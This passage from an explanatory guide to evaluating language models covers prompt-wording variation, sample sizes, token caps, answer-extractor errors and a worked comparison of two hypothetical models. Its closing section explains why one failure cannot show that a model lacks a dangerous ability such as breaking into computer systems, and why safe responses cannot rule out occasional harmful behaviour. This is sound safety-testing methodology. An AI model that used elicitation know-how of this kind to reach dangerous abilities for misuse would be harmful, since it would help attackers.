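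*DOVE*, a public dataset built by Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), helps to decide what to vary. It has more than 250 million pairs of a reworded prompt and a model's output. The prompts vary in several ways at once, such as the wording of the instruction, the labels on the answer options and the punctuation between them. Varying one feature at a time would miss cases where a particular instruction works badly only with numbered options. Five versions of each of three features make 125 possible prompts, and a random sample of eight or ten gives a fair estimate of the average score over all of them.

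The models in *DOVE* predate the current reasoning models, which seem less sensitive to wording. The dataset is therefore a better guide to which prompt features to vary than to how much a new model's score will change.

When comparing two models, the tester should use the same sample of prompts for both and look at the gap between them under each prompt. A confusing prompt may lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged. If the gap has a standard deviation of s points across prompts in a small pilot, and the tester wants to know the average gap to within m points, the number of prompts needed is roughly

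number of prompts = (2 × s / m)²

| Standard deviation of the gap | Within 2 points | Within 1.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 points | 16 | 29 | 64 |
| 8 points | 64 | 114 | 256 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed when its result is below about ten, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. It also treats the questions as fixed, so it doesn't include the error from the choice of questions.

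A report should then give the average score, the lowest and highest scores, and the number of prompts. The number matters because the range grows as the tester tries more prompts. With a standard deviation of two points, scores from four prompts typically span about four points and scores from 100 prompts span about ten, even though the model is equally sensitive to wording.

The average suits readers who will write their own prompt without much testing. Readers who plan to tune the prompt may care more about the best score, but the tester needs new questions to measure it.

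### A comparison from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two models, Cedar and Maple, solves more maths problems when both have enough tokens to finish their answers. The test has 400 questions. In the first run, with one prompt and a cap of 2,048 tokens, Cedar scores 70% and Maple scores 62%.

Cedar correctly answers 70 questions that Maple gets wrong, and Maple correctly answers 38 that Cedar gets wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the significance test can't show whether the token cap or the answer extractor favours Cedar.

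The tester first calibrates the cap on separate practice questions. Verma recommends raising it until the truncation rate is near zero and the score is within a set distance of its plateau, and doing this again for each model and task. On 100 practice questions, the truncation rates are:

| Token cap | Cedar | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2% | 21% |
| 4,096 | 0% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 3% |
| 16,384 | 0% | 1% |

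Maple's truncation rate at the original token limit was 21%, which is larger than Cedar's eight-point lead, so the first result wasn't enough to rank the two models. The tester sets the limit to 16,384 tokens for both, which makes no difference to Cedar because it stops long before the limit. The tester then reruns every question, including those that weren't truncated, and Cedar scores 71% and Maple 74%.

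The tester next chooses the prompts. In a pilot with four wordings, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of about two points. To estimate the average gap to within 1.5 points, the tester needs eight wordings, according to the table above. If the comparison were about one particular product, the tester would use only that product's prompt.

Before paying for the full runs, the tester reads 50 responses from each model that the extractor marked wrong. One of Cedar's was right, and so were ten of Maple's, because Maple often writes 3/4 where the stored answer is 0.75. The tester also reads some responses marked right and finds no wrong answers among them. The tester then repairs the extractor and marks the saved responses again, which gives Cedar 71.5% and Maple 79%. Finally, the tester checks a few responses to each of the other prompts, since different wording can change the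 form of the answer.

Reading the questions can reveal errors too. In the version of the TruthfulQA benchmark that Manik and Wang first prepared, the right answer was option A for all 500 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same model would have scored 23.8%.

The tester now runs both models on all 400 questions with each of the eight prompts:

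| Prompt | Cedar | Maple | Maple's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 71.5% | 79.0% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 77.5% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 78.5% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 73.0% | 78.0% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 71.0% | 80.0% | 9.0 |
| 6 | 72.5% | 76.5% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 69.5% | 77.0% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 72.5% | 77.5% | 5.0 |
| Average | 71.5% | 78.0% | 6.5 |

Maple leads under every prompt, by four to nine points. To see how much of the variation in the lead comes from the wording, the tester runs prompt 1 again for both models. If 30 marks change for each model, run-to-run variation alone would give the lead a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The observed standard deviation across the prompts is 1.9 points, and subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points due to the wording. Without the repeat, the tester might have attributed all the variation to the wording.

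In the last calculation, the tester averages each model's eight marks on each question and takes the difference between the two averages. Suppose these 400 differences have a standard deviation of 0.36. Dividing by √400 gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and allowing for the choice of prompts raises it to about 1.9. Maple's 6.5-point lead therefore has a 95% interval from about 3 to 10 points.

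| Stage | Cedar | Maple | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, cap of 2,048 | 70% | 62% | Cedar by 8 points |
| Cap of 16,384 | 71% | 74% | Maple by 3 |
| Repaired extractor | 71.5% | 79% | Maple by 7.5 |
| Average of eight prompts | 71.5% | 78% | Maple by 6.5 |

Most of the reversal came from the token cap and the extractor. The extra prompts and runs hardly changed the result, but they showed that it didn't depend on a lucky wording or run.

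Finally, the tester publishes the scores with the number of tokens or the cost. Verma recommends reporting the cap, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap, and the conditions under which the software stops a response. Suppose Cedar uses 600 tokens per question and Maple uses 1,800, and both cost $10 per million tokens. For 1,000 questions, Cedar costs $6 and gets about 715 right, and Maple costs $18 and gets about 780 right. Each extra right answer costs about 18 cents, which is cheap for a company checking engineering calculations but may be too much for a free homework app.

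If the app's developers must limit responses to 2,048 tokens, they need to compare the models separately with that cap and the repaired extractor. Cedar might well score higher under those conditions, and Maple's higher score with a generous cap wouldn't invalidate that result.

### Why a success tells more than a failure

Safety testers often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a protected computer system. If it succeeds in a single call, it has the ability, as long as the task is too hard to solve by luck and someone has checked that the result works. A failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because the response may have hit the token cap, the prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have refused or needed more effort or a tool.

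GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026 show how far a failure can mislead. The model was the same in all three cases:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% |
| Schema, a harness from Impossible Research and two universities | 95.35% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol's 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game on which Sol scored below 80, using maximum effort, and kept the higher score. The games are public, so the team may also have tuned the harness to them. But neither is likely to explain a rise of 82 points, and it would have been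 wrong to conclude from the official score that Sol couldn't learn unfamiliar games.

The high score reflects both the model and the harness, which matters when ranking models. It is still the relevant figure for a safety test if people who might misuse the model could build a similar harness.

Repeating a failed test helps, but slowly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that a 95% confidence limit still allows is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

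| Failures in a row | Success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can easily try again, since 300 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. The limits in the table apply only to the settings tested. If a model fails 300 times under a token cap that is too low, the tester doesn't know what it would do with a higher cap.

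To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a tester needs to run it at its best settings, with a high token limit, high reasoning effort, suitable tools and several prompts. The tester can check the setup by also giving the model an easier version of the task. If the model fails that too, even though other evidence shows it has the necessary skills, the setup is probably at fault.

In a test of behaviour, one harmful response shows that the model can behave harmfully, but one safe response doesn't rule that out. Under the limits above, even 100 safe responses in a row are compatible with harmful behaviour in up to 3% of calls.

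Calling each model once is a poor way to rank two models, because a single success does not show how often a model would succeed. If both models succeed half the time, one will succeed and the other fail in half of all such comparisons.
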